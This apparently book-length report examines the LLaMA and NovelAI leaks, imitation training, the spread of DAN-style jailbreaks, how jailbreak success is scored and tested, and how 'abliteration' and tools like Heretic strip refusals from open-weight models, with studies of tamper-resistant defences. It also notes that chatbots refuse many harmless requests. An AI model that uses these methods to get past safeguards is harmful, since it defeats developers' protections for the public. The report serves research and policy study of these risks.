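Alpaca and Vicuna were both trained on the outputs of a hosted model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much such training achieves by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. About 70 paid raters then compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. The raters judged about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

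On tests with definite right answers, the picture was very different. Training on general ChatGPT conversations did not raise the models' scores in general knowledge, programming or factual questions, and sometimes lowered them. The results for factual questions were as follows:

| Model | Before imitation | After training on general conversations | After training on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
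| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | – | – |

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style, including when to answer with a list. GPT-4 rated 57 per cent of the original LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone, against 98 per cent after imitation training. A rater without specialist knowledge, or without time to check, could easily mistake this style for competence. The five students who compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 could have made the same mistake, and so could GPT-4 as a judge, since its ratings followed the same pattern as the paid raters'. Vicuna's makers later improved their evaluation methods. By June, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) was ranking models by 42,000 anonymous votes, a set of harder conversations and a standard knowledge test.

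Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open models would improve mainly through better base models (the weights before any fine-tuning). That has held up well. Meta (2023) released Llama 2 on 18 July, free for research and commercial use, and hobbyists switched to it from the leaked version. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) credit DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, with meaningfully rivalling the leading models of the time. The best open models still trail the best hosted ones, however.

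The verdict on imitation now looks too harsh. The last column of the table already showed signs of this, since about 6,000 well-chosen examples closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT on one narrow skill. DeepSeek later trained several small models on R1's worked solutions, and they became much better at mathematics. Imitation seems to work when the base model is strong and the examples cover the skill in question. Developers of hosted models evidently think so too, since Anthropic put fake tool definitions into Claude Code to spoil the data of anyone trying it.

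### A stolen image model

On 6 October 2022, three days after NovelAI began selling its picture generator, hackers took the model and its training code. NovelAI had made the model by training Stable Diffusion, which was already public, on a large collection of anime-style images. Unlike the LLaMA leak, which gave outsiders a base model, this theft gave them expensive fine-tuning of a base model they already had.

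Outsiders adapted their software within days of the leak. According to novelai.dev, an anonymous Chinese community log, by 10 October the most popular free program for running image models could run on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory. On 11 October the program gained a setting that made its pictures close to those from NovelAI's paid service. Later that month download links were failing, and the log carried a request for readers with spare capacity to host copies.

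Model makers then blended the stolen weights into other models. Two models that descend from the same parent have weights in matching positions, so a program can simply average them:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B.$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of weights, and $\alpha$ is the second set's share of the blend, so $\alpha = 0.3$ gives a model that is 70 per cent the first and 30 per cent the second. Blending takes minutes on a home computer and needs no training images. NovelAI's model and many hobbyist ones were derived from Stable Diffusion, so they blended easily. Users generally believed that Anything V3, one of the most popular anime models of that winter, was such a blend. Nobody has a reliable count of the others, because people who made blends often didn't say which models they had used, and those using stolen weights had a reason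 not to. Hobbyists also shared small adapters, including many made to depict real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found over 34,000 models labelled "celebrity" on one site.

### Who gained

The Google memo called Meta "the one clear winner" of the LLaMA leak, because thousands of people were improving software and methods that fitted Meta's design, and Meta could use whatever they published. Meta also lost no sales, since it had never charged for LLaMA. NovelAI was in a much worse position because it charged $10 to $25 a month for pictures that anyone with a suitable graphics card could now make for free.

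NovelAI survived the theft, however. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan et al., 2024) describes the company's third image model, which it built on a newer version of Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 NovelAI published its first image model for research and personal use, according to the model's *nai-anime-v1-full* page. Hobbyists had been using the stolen copy for 22 months by then. It is unknown how many subscriptions the company lost because of the theft.

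Artists who could have lost work to the leaked model did surprisingly well, at least at first. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) used the leak as a natural experiment on Mihuashi, a Chinese website where customers commission artists. They compared orders for anime character portraits, which NovelAI's model could produce, with orders for wallpapers, which it handled poorly, before and after the leak. They report that portrait prices fell by 64 per cent while orders rose by 121 per cent and revenue by 56 per cent. Artists who had joined before the leak won 97 per cent of the later orders.

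Those percentages can't all be right. If prices fell by 64 per cent and orders rose by 121 per cent, revenue would fall by about a fifth. The study's estimates are changes in logarithms, which it reads directly as percentages. That works for small changes but not for large ones. Converted properly, they are

$$e^{-0.643} - 1 \approx -47\%, \qquad e^{1.21} - 1 \approx +235\%, \qquad e^{0.567} - 1 \approx +76\%.$$

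These figures agree with each other, and they make the result more favourable to artists. But the study has only one comparison market, so its claims of statistical significance are weak. Anything else that affected portraits differently from wallpapers that winter would look like an effect of the leak. Much of the fall in the average price came from new, cheap orders for personal use, and prices for commercial work fell by only about 9 per cent. The data end in February 2023, when image models were still poor at revising a picture to a customer's wishes, so the study doesn't show how the same artists fared later.

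### How much the leak itself added

Alpaca probably didn't depend on the leak. The Stanford group worked openly and asked Meta for guidance on releasing the weights, which suggests that they had permission to use LLaMA. Without the leak, they would presumably have published the same recipe on the same day, and other approved researchers could have followed it. There may have been many such researchers. Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023) reported that Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, though the number it approved is unclear. If it approved even a few thousand, someone was likely to pass the files on eventually.

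Anyone could have applied the recipe to older public models, and some people did. On 24 March Willison reported that Databricks, a software company, had made GPT-J behave much more like ChatGPT by fine-tuning it on Alpaca's examples. GPT-J has 6 billion weights and had been public since 2021. Another developer had already adapted llama.cpp to run the BLOOM models, public since July 2022, at 16 tokens per second on a laptop. On 28 March the chip company Cerebras released a new family of models that it had trained from scratch. According to the Google memo, this meant that hobbyists no longer depended on LLaMA.

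That probably went too far, because none of those models was as good as LLaMA for its size, and someone with a laptop needed a small model. The leak gave the general public a good small model at most four and a half months early, counting from 3 March to the release of Llama 2. That assumes Meta would have released Llama 2 on the same terms without the leak. It may already have been planning to, since its chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to its commercial success. But outsiders had also just done months of useful, unpaid work on Meta's model, which can only have strengthened the case for open release. More than 150,000 people or organisations asked to download Llama 2 in its first week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023).

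The software and habits that developed around the leaked model outlasted it. Lee and colleagues studied r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models on their own machines, from its first posts on 10 March 2023 to January 2025. One member released a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to train larger versions, so other members donated computing time and produced them in three sizes. Another grew tired of llama.cpp updates that broke older files and started a more stable version. Open models released since then have benefited from this work, whatever their origin.

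### What people wanted, and what others feared

In Lee and colleagues' study, the forum's members gave four main reasons for running their own models. They wanted a model that would not change without warning, and they wanted to keep their data private. One member used a model in therapy work and could not send patients' information to a company. Members also liked being able to experiment without paying usage fees. One said that processing 8 billion tokens cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Some wanted a model that didn't refuse requests, often for horror stories or erotic role-play. But members also complained about difficult installation and weaker performance, and some found hosted models cheaper for heavy work.

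The researchers read 134 busy discussions closely, so their study is a good guide to what keen users say in public. It can't show how common each motive is, and fraudsters are unlikely to explain their plans in such discussions.

In March 2023 many people expected fraud to be the main result. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) quoted the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish: "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Hackaday (2023) called "sophisticated spam" the easy answer to what people would do with LLaMA, and Willison's worries included automated romance scams. Presser disagreed, arguing that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack.

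Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta about the leak. Their letter, *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023), warned of spam, fraud and malware. It pointed out that LLaMA would write a note impersonating somebody's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. But the actual uses it cited were people automating their Tinder conversations and the Stanford demonstration that had given wrong and troubling answers. Another early case was a Discord chatbot that users prompted to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, its maker said the weights came from a legitimate download, so the leak may have played no part.

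This is weak evidence of harm, but three months is a short time, and a phishing email doesn't show which model wrote it. Investigators have since documented many scams that used AI. To link them to the LLaMA leak, investigators would have to show that the scammers used the leaked weights and that a hosted model or an older public one would not have worked as well. The senators asked Meta whether it was tracking the model's use in fraud and spam aimed at its own users. That was a sensible place to look, because Meta could see the messages arriving on Facebook and Instagram even though it could no longer see who was running the model.

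## Published jailbreaks against hosted chatbots

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its users began trading prompts that got it to answer questions it normally refused. The best-known family was called DAN, short for "do anything now". These users sent their prompts to a model that OpenAI hosted and could change, whereas the people who downloaded LLaMA had their own copies.

### How prompts spread in 2023

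In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They searched three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Relying mostly on users' labels, they counted 1,405 as jailbreaks.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. These 28 made up 3.5 per cent of the accounts and shared about 250 prompts, or up to 18 per cent of the total. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers between February and October 2023, and quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

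The researchers then sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families involved two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 largest involved an average of 24 accounts and lasted an average of 208 days. Popular prompts were more likely to be highly effective, but some obscure ones worked just as well. Of 129 prompts sampled from the small families, 16 worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

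The first DAN prompt in the collection appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants appeared on other forums and on Discord a month later. Prompts usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord. From September, however, websites supplied more than 75 per cent of the jailbreaks, so newcomers no longer had to find the right chat group. FlowGPT, where anyone could post and tag a prompt, became the largest single source.

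Some groups tried to keep their prompts from spreading. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, apparently because members asked each other not to post them in public, where OpenAI might notice. The dates therefore show when a prompt became easy to find, which may be months after somebody wrote it. Prompts that stayed in private groups don't appear at all.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count on the same scale since. The closest successor is *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey that asked people about their habits but did not collect prompts. Judging by its percentages, it covered about 900 chatbot users, of whom 228, or a quarter, said they had tried a jailbreak. Men were twice as likely as women to have done so. Of the 168 men who had tried one, 85 had wanted information that the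 chatbot refused to give, and slightly more had been looking for entertainment or testing the limits. Wanting refused information isn't proof of bad intent, since chatbots also refuse many harmless requests.

### One change for every user

The developer of a hosted model can stop a jailbreak by retraining the model to refuse, screening prompts before they reach the model, checking answers before the user sees them, or closing accounts. Any of these changes can apply to every user at once, including people who saved the prompt on their own computers.

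Shen and colleagues measured the effect by trying 55 prompts from the large families on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage of forbidden questions that each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Without a jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41 | 69 | 99.8 |
| June 2023 | 41 | 67 | 99.7 |
| November 2023 | 42 | 10 | 48 |

The figures in the first column are high because the questions covered 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy prohibited, including political lobbying and legal advice, and the model usually answered questions on those two freely. The March version answered 5 per cent of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and an average of 52 per cent with one.

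OpenAI had not announced any new safeguard in the November version. But when the researchers combined the old jailbreaks with harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 makes, the model still refused. It was evidently reacting to the jailbreak and not to the question. DAN had been public for ten months by then. (OpenAI may have acted earlier on the ChatGPT website, since the researchers tested fixed versions that it offered to programmers.)

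A defence that recognises known jailbreaks can miss reworded ones, which can still work because the model retains the knowledge they are meant to unlock. Small wording changes to the best prompt raised its success rate against the November version from 48 to as much as 86 per cent, and an attacker typically needed fewer than ten attempts to see an improvement. Three prompts from the small families worked more than 80 per cent of the time without any changes. If OpenAI had blocked everything that looked vaguely similar, it would probably also have blocked role-playing games that ordinary users enjoyed, because most jailbreaks closely resembled them.

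Developers now rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that judge whether a request or an answer is dangerous, but stricter classifiers also block more harmless requests. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Users doing routine programming now get more false alarms, and the system passes their blocked requests to an older model.

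The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the defences against a wider range of attacks. Researchers tried four kinds of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and had three judge models recheck every apparent success. Fixed tricks for disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that kept adjusting to the model's replies.

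Copying an old jailbreak prompt from a website is close to useless against the best-defended models. It can still work against other models, because one company's fix doesn't protect another company's customers. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that some recent systems still gave way to basic, widely available jailbreaks (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

### Whether the answers are any good

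People who publish jailbreaks often exaggerate. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed public claims, made shortly after Fable 5's release, that somebody had jailbroken it with a prompt. Academics have exaggerated too. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) noted that many papers claimed success rates near 100 per cent, and found that the usual scoring methods rated jailbreaks as much more effective than human judges did.

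A common mistake was to count any answer that wasn't a refusal. Under StrongREJECT, a grading model records whether the chatbot refused ($r$ = 1 if it did, 0 if not) and rates how convincing ($c$) and how specific ($s$) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$(1-r)\times\frac{c+s-2}{8}.$$

A vague answer with $c = 3$ and $s = 1$ scores 0.25, whereas a simple count of non-refusals would give it 1. Researchers still use this rubric, which appears in full in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026). Its weakness is that a convincing answer can be wrong, and the grader must choose the higher mark when in doubt.

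*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) deals with that problem by using questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics. The researchers made a model refuse such questions, jailbroke it, and compared its accuracy with that of the same model before they had made it refuse. The tax is the share of accuracy lost:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{before}}}.$$

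If a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly but only 60% when jailbroken, it has lost a third of its accuracy, so the jailbreak tax is a third. The calculation includes only questions that the jailbroken model answers, so a jailbreak that often fails to get an answer doesn't have a higher tax for that reason.

Stronger models appear to lose less of their ability when jailbroken, which makes earlier evidence that jailbreaks degrade models much less reassuring. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five of Anthropic's models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1 per cent of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 per cent when allowed to think as long as possible. Many of the jailbreaks disguise the question by encoding it, and the weaker models often failed to decode it. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 did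 better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

The tests were multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology, and the jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary trial on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40 per cent. The loss may therefore still matter for the extended help that a serious attacker would want.

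Anthropic's current classifiers also nearly always caught most of the 28 jailbreaks. Some elaborate codes got past more than half the time, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third. The exception was an automated attack that UK AISI had announced in February 2026. It got at least 23 of 25 harmful biology requests past the classifier on each protected model, and the models' accuracy fell by less than 5 per cent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. That seems right if the attacker is skilled, though somebody who copies a prompt from a forum will usually do much worse.

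### How long a new one takes to find

UK AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks. Davies, who leads this work, called a universal jailbreak "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). By December 2025 the testers had found one for every system they had examined.

The institute's most quoted figures come from tests of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to break the second's, about 40 times as long. This is real progress, but some of the difference arose because the expert found and applied an already public weakness in the first test and had to invent a new jailbreak in the second. The figures don't show how much.

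Chatbots are best defended against biological misuse. For one model, Davies put the time needed to break its safeguards at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break. In UK AISI's data, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack, and the institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more.

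The 2026 results are mixed. Anthropic wrote in June that testers, including UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release and none had found a universal jailbreak. Still none had been found by the end of that month. For GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI fixed those, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. These results don't prove that Fable 5 is safer, because the testers may have had different access and aims, and Anthropic was describing its own product.

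Official testers can also have advantages over outsiders. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations. An outsider would probably need longer than seven hours. But seven hours is one working day, and the 28 persistent accounts of 2023 each kept going for more than three months. Once one of these people posts a working jailbreak, others can use it without having to find their own.

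Expert time is becoming a less useful measure of the effort needed to find a jailbreak as the search becomes automated. OpenAI used over 700,000 processor-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). One data-centre processor would take about 80 years to run for that long.

### What each side got from publication

Published jailbreaks gave defenders test material. Shen and colleagues released their 1,405 jailbreaks as a dataset that any developer could run against a new model. The 28 jailbreaks in Anthropic's 2026 experiment included published academic attacks, among them the automatic method from July 2023. Developers can also train classifiers on known jailbreaks.

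But developers can also learn from jailbreaks that aren't public. Most of Anthropic's 28 jailbreaks came from its bounty programme and from government testers. The company now takes reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. Large companies also find many jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI improved the safeguards on GPT-5.6 partly by extending them to cover universal jailbreaks that its own automated search had found.

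Publication mainly helps people outside those arrangements, such as small developers, academics and customers who want to know whether a company's safety claims are true. It can also put pressure on companies that ignore private reports. Shen's group told OpenAI, three other developers and FlowGPT what it had found, and by the time it submitted the paper only one of the five, the Vicuna developer LMSYS, had acknowledged the message. (FlowGPT's security team did later look into it.)

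Attackers got a working prompt without any effort, and it often worked on several models. Most of the 2023 prompts were written for ChatGPT, but the best also succeeded at least 91 per cent of the time on each of the four models from other developers that Shen's group tested. Attackers could also use a published prompt as a starting point for variants, even after OpenAI had blocked the original.

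Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of hacking-related jailbreaks gives a technique the full score for "discoverability" if it is already public, and none if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The other three scores measure how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how little effort it needs. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets an overall rating of zero, even if it is public. Anthropic would prefer researchers to report to it privately, but the scale makes sense. Posting a prompt that gets a chatbot to swear does almost no harm, while posting one that reliably unlocks expert help with an attack could do a lot in the days or weeks before the developer blocks it.

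## Removing safety training from downloadable models

A company that hosts a chatbot can block a published jailbreak for every user at once. People who download an open-weight model don't need a jailbreak, because they can change the weights so that the model stops refusing. Some upload the modified models, usually calling them "uncensored".

### From a research paper to one command

In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusals in many chat models depend on one simple internal feature. Suppressing this feature in the weights produces a model that rarely refuses but keeps most of its other abilities. Hobbyists turned the finding into a manual technique known as "abliteration".

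Fine-tuning could already remove a model's safety training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) mentions a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. But both fine-tuning and abliteration took skill, and abliterating a model by hand required a working knowledge of its internals.

In late 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann published Heretic, a free program that removes a model's safety training with a single command. This can take only a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, which have been altered to suppress refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024.

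Heretic lowers the skill an attacker needs to make this change to the weights from the fourth tier of the scale described earlier to about the second, the level needed just to run a model. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that many users would lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but lack of skill is no longer much of an obstacle.

### What 10a Labs counted

The AI security company 10a Labs gives the most detailed account of this activity in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific makers had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected about 30 per cent as irrelevant. Of the 12,360 that remained, 3,471 were original safety-stripped models and 8,164 were repackaged copies,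 mostly quantized for home computers. The rest were either blends with other models or sets of training data for removing safeguards.

That makes an average of about 2.4 copies per original, but the copies were very unevenly spread. One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. Without that maker, the overall average falls to 1.9.

The people who strip safety training from models and the people who repackage those models are mostly different. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 makers of safety-stripped models, of whom 61 per cent had published only one and 24 per cent also repackaged models. Repackaging was much more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52 per cent of the copies and the largest alone producing 36 per cent. The owner of the third account claims to belong to the first one's team, so the three accounts may be only two operations. The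 largest account takes requests from the public, so a single request can lead to a version of a model that is convenient to run at home.

10a Labs concludes that acting against a few repackagers would affect supply more than pursuing hundreds of makers. A partial test came later, when the second-largest account disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says the models survive as copies elsewhere, which is likely, but it doesn't say how many of the 936 people can still find.

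### How much the tool changed

Heretic quickly increased production. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards. The total number of makers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. About 49 per cent of Heretic's users stopped after one model, compared with 69 to 75 per cent of people who used fine-tuning.

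Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for about 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout the later period, people were making about 183 models a month with Heretic and 155 by other means, and the 155 alone is well above the earlier average of 89. Some of those 155 may be unlabelled Heretic output, because 21 per cent of all originals carried no sign of how people made them. But an average over 22 months also hides any growth within those months, and people had more and more open-weight models to strip. Chinese models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen family, rose from 1 per cent of new safety-stripped uploads in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025.

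### Applications grew before the tool arrived

10a Labs also searched GitHub for software built on these models. It found 1,643 applications, out of 44,705 candidates, that use or recommend a safety-stripped model. Developers published about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic existed.

It happened as Ollama matured. Ollama is a free program that downloads a model and runs it with one command. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models powers 30 per cent of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's catalogue.

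Developers evidently had enough safety-stripped models before Heretic, but they had lacked an easy way to install one until Ollama. The timing is only moderate evidence of Ollama's effect, because developers were building more AI software of every kind in 2025, and 10a Labs did not compare these applications with ones that use ordinary models. Dolphin's popularity is better evidence, because developers could choose from many hundreds of models and nearly a third chose this family, which was especially easy to install.

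10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious. This category is rather broad, since it includes content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards as well as hacking, fraud and malware. 10a Labs called all the others "ambiguous" and reported none as harmless, even though 16 per cent of the total were tools for processing documents. Most of the applications probably have few users. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, an average of about seven each.

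The study's greatest weakness is that an AI classifier sorted everything once and no human checked a sample. Mistakes would distort the count of applications most, because fewer than 4 per cent of the candidates qualified. If the classifier wrongly accepted 1 per cent of the 43,000 or so others, it would have added 430 false applications, about a quarter of the total. Other limits make the counts too low. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, and 10a Labs did not cover private projects or other model-sharing sites, such as China's ModelScope.

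### Whether the models really comply

A model's maker may call it "uncensored" without having removed much. Sokhansanj tested this on 20 safety-stripped models and five unaltered ones, using 50 unsafe requests. GPT-5 graded the answers, and it agreed with Sokhansanj's own labels on 99.3 per cent of a sample of 300, the kind of check that 10a Labs left out. The safety-stripped models complied with 80.0 per cent of the requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2 per cent. (10a Labs quotes a figure of 74.1 per cent, which comes from Sokhansanj's preprint of September 2025. The published article replaced it a month later.)

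Many readers would not consider some of the requests unsafe. Sokhansanj based some on Chinese regulations, so they include a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty and ideas for organising an unsanctioned strike in Shenzhen. For plainly harmful instructions, such as a phishing script aimed at elderly people, compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75 per cent. Larger models did not comply more than smaller ones. The test measured whether a model tried to help, not whether its answer would work, so it provides little evidence of how dangerous the models are.

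Sokhansanj also surveyed Hugging Face and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. This count isn't comparable with 10a Labs' total because Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", and a model for role-playing games may still have all its safeguards. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 17,104 search results and used a different automated method to identify about 11,000 safety-stripped models.

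People had downloaded Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories about 43 million times in all, only slightly more than the 38 million downloads of a single ordinary Qwen model. Five accounts received 60.6 per cent of the 43 million. Versions labelled as quantized received 10 per cent, but the true share for quantized versions is almost certainly higher, because Sokhansanj counted unlabelled models as full precision and the largest repackager alone had 21.5 per cent of all the downloads. The 10 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that repackagers matter less than 10a Labs believes.

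### Why people want them

People who write crime fiction or study malware are annoyed when models refuse harmless requests. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR models without guardrails are useful for cybersecurity research and for catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said police might use such a model to simulate possible attacks.

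Weidmann's defence of Heretic is more political. He compares an AI model to a search engine and objects to a very small group of companies deciding what is acceptable. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. He is working to keep Heretic available even if hosting sites take abliterated models down.

There is also commercial demand for these models. Venice.ai, which sells access to many AI models, commissioned Dolphin's creator to make a version of a Mistral model with the safety training removed. Venice.ai also sells an "uncensored" service for $0.20 per million tokens of input, so customers don't need a powerful computer or technical knowledge.

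The security and police uses are real, but they don't require public release. A developer could give vetted organisations restricted access to a model that refuses less. That would not help a novelist, or somebody who doesn't want a company to decide what they may ask. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group in 10a Labs' study, at 37 per cent of applications, and their users could have almost any motive. Criminals also use safety-stripped models, but nobody knows what share of use is criminal.

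### Making safeguards harder to remove

Some developers and academics have tried to train models whose safeguards survive tampering, with poor results so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test, since a model that complies but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

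Every model's safeguards failed under the worst attack, with each model scoring above 0.74 out of 1 on StrongREJECT, the rubric for judging jailbroken answers. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored only about 18 per cent on the general test, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended version. Models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights did no better in preliminary tests. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the safeguards, so a company that adapts a model for its own customers may partly remove them by accident.

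"Unlearning" methods try to erase dangerous knowledge from a model after its main training, but they seem to hide the knowledge more than remove it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these methods. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one small adjustment to the model's weights. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods resist several hundred steps when others test them.

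### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. Abliteration would then remove the model's refusals, but the model would still lack the information needed to answer.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch to test the effect of filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8 or 9 per cent of the total. The filtered models did badly on questions about biological threats but as well as unfiltered models on other subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training.

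This is the best result so far for a model of that size, but it isn't expensive to overcome. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time. The paper also reports tests of filtering on specialised biology models, which were trained without viral proteins. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

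Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think this could be the real obstacle, because the relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Good data on dangerous subjects would presumably be harder to get. That would stop most people from restoring the knowledge themselves, but they could still download a model in which a well-resourced group had restored it.

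Filtering has other gaps. A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a defence after training, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence they tried. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent simpler behaviour, such as insults, which requires no specialised knowledge. It is poorly suited to preventing hacking because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Its effectiveness also depends on how well the developer does the filtering, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

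The advantage of filtering over unlearning may grow with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that it did in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, then combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered out the fifth of the training text that was most medical. For the suppression, they adjusted the model at regular intervals during training to make it worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how much medical text an attacker needed to bring a model with 1 billion weights back to the level of an unfiltered one.

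| Defence | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering out documents, then unlearning | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering out individual medical tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering out documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

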